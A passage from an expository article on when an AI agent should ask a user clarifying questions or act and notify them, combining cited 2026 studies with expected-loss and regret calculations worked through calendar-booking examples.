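with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. The prompt gave the model both prices, α and β. Before training, it asked more questions about general knowledge when the price of a question rose. The researchers then had it practise with a simulated user at different prices, and trained it on the conversations that scored highest. It learned to ask less as the price rose, including at prices it had not seen in training.

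| Average score on ambiguous questions | General knowledge | Financial documents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt states the prices | −34.5 | 11.5 |
| Prompt states the prices, model reasons first | −20.1 | 33.0 |
| Always answers directly | 1.3 | 42.4 |
| Trained to use the prices | 6.6 | 54.3 |
| Trained, with the best choice of actions in hindsight | 15.8 | 65.2 |

Without training, the model would have done better to ignore the prices and always answer directly. Training also taught the model to write better questions and answers, so part of the improvement is unrelated to prices. Berant and colleagues leave open how to find out a user's prices.

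The probability of being right could be an input too. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) considers a model that can answer a factual question at once or look it up first, and includes an estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly unaided. A right answer is worth 1 immediately and γ after a look-up, where γ is at most 1. If looking it up leads to a right answer with probability r, the model should answer at once when

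p > γ · r

With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.95, the threshold is 0.855. A less reliable source lowers the threshold, so the agent does better to act on a weaker guess, as it does when a user's answers are unreliable.

### Asking for the most information

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested their objection to expected-information methods, which choose the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. They changed REVOIR to value lower uncertainty instead of better answers. With Llama 3.1 8B and the most generous allowance for long messages, the changed version asked 9.1 questions per task and scored 0.536 for correctness, while the original asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. The extra questions reduced the agent's uncertainty about details that didn't improve the answer.

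Information can still be a useful training signal. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. They rewarded it according to how much each question and answer raised its own estimate of the probability of the user's true goal. The reward for not asking was zero. The success rate without questions was 15.4%. It was slightly lower when the untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task. After training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task, and the success rate was 17.8%.

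That is about 54 questions for each extra success. At 2 minutes per question, asking saves the user time only if a failed task loses them more than about 108 minutes. The reward does not penalize questions, so training does not discourage the model from asking when the remaining answers would be informative but not worth the interruption.

### Acting first and telling the user

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether agents would ask fewer questions if the user could correct them after they acted. When REVOIR had only one chance to answer, it asked 5.6 questions at the most generous allowance. When the user could correct a wrong answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its final answers were about as accurate. Allowing corrections had the opposite effect on an agent that asked until its uncertainty was low enough. Its questions rose from 3.9 to 9.9 because its rule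 did not account for the possibility that a correction might be less trouble than a question.

The simulated users read every answer, but a real user may not notice a wrong booking unless the agent mentions it. Suppose reading a notice takes n minutes and the user catches a share c of mistakes, each of which then takes ℓ minutes to fix. Uncaught mistakes still lose L. The expected loss from acting and telling the user is

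n + (1 − p) · [cℓ + (1 − c)L]

For Bob's lunch, the agent could put a provisional entry in the user's calendar, send a short notice and wait before emailing Bob. Suppose the notice takes 15 seconds to read, the user catches 80% of wrong dates, and fixing one takes 3 minutes. A mistake then wastes an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.4 minutes instead of 20. At a confidence of 0.8, the expected loss is about 1.5 minutes if the agent sends a notice, 2 if it asks and 4 if it books without doing either.

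With these numbers, a notice is the best option whenever the agent's confidence is between 0.73 and 0.98. A notice also makes misjudged confidence less harmful. If the agent overestimates its chance of success by 10 percentage points, it underestimates the expected loss by 0.64 minutes with a notice and 2 minutes with a silent booking. But if the user has stopped reading notices and catches only 5% of mistakes, a notice is never the best option.

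For a factual question, the agent can sometimes avoid the choice by covering several meanings. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* and listed the actors from several versions of the film. With this style, the model scored higher when it asked nothing than with any method that asked questions. But the scoring didn't penalise length, and a user who is driving may prefer a short question to a long list. Similarly, the agent could hold both Thursdays in the calendar until the user chose one, but it shouldn't send Bob two invitations.

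### When the confidence is only a range

Sometimes past cases show only that the agent's chance of success is between a and b. If a is above the action threshold t* = 1 − K/L, the agent should act, and if b is below it, the agent should ask. If the threshold is between a and b, the choice depends on what the developer wants to guard against.

One option is to minimise the largest possible regret. Acting is most regrettable if the true chance is a, and the regret is then L(t* − a). Asking is most regrettable if the true chance is b, and the regret is then L(b − t*). The agent should therefore act when

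t* − a < b − t*, or equivalently (a + b)/2 > t*

In other words, it compares the midpoint of the range with the usual threshold.

The other option is to minimise the largest possible expected loss. The expected loss from acting could be as high as (1 − a)L, while the loss from asking is always K. The agent should act only if (1 − a)L < K, which means that a, the lower end of the range, has to be above t*, so the agent always asks when t* is inside the range.

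Suppose the range is 0.84 to 0.98, with L = 20 and K = 2, so the threshold is 0.9.

| | Act | Ask | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest regret | 20 × (0.90 − 0.84) = 1.2 minutes | 20 × (0.98 − 0.90) = 1.6 minutes | Act |
| Largest expected loss | 20 × (1 − 0.84) = 3.2 minutes | 2 minutes | Ask |

The agent acts under the first rule, which uses the midpoint of 0.91, but asks under the second, which uses the lower end of 0.84. Minimising the largest regret makes sense for lunch bookings, where neither error is serious and needless questions waste time. Minimising the largest expected loss suits a user who would rather answer some unnecessary questions than risk a higher average loss from mistakes.

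An agent that handles many similar requests could also act on a random 57% of them and ask about the rest. Its average regret would then be at most about 0.7 minutes per request, whichever end of the range is correct, and the answers to its questions would narrow the range.

For very serious mistakes, the two rules nearly always agree. For example, the threshold for the command that might delete a database is about 0.9992. The upper end of the range can't be above 1, so the midpoint can exceed the threshold only if the lower end is above about 0.9983. An agent whose past record shows only that it succeeds between 99% and 100% of the time should ask under either rule.
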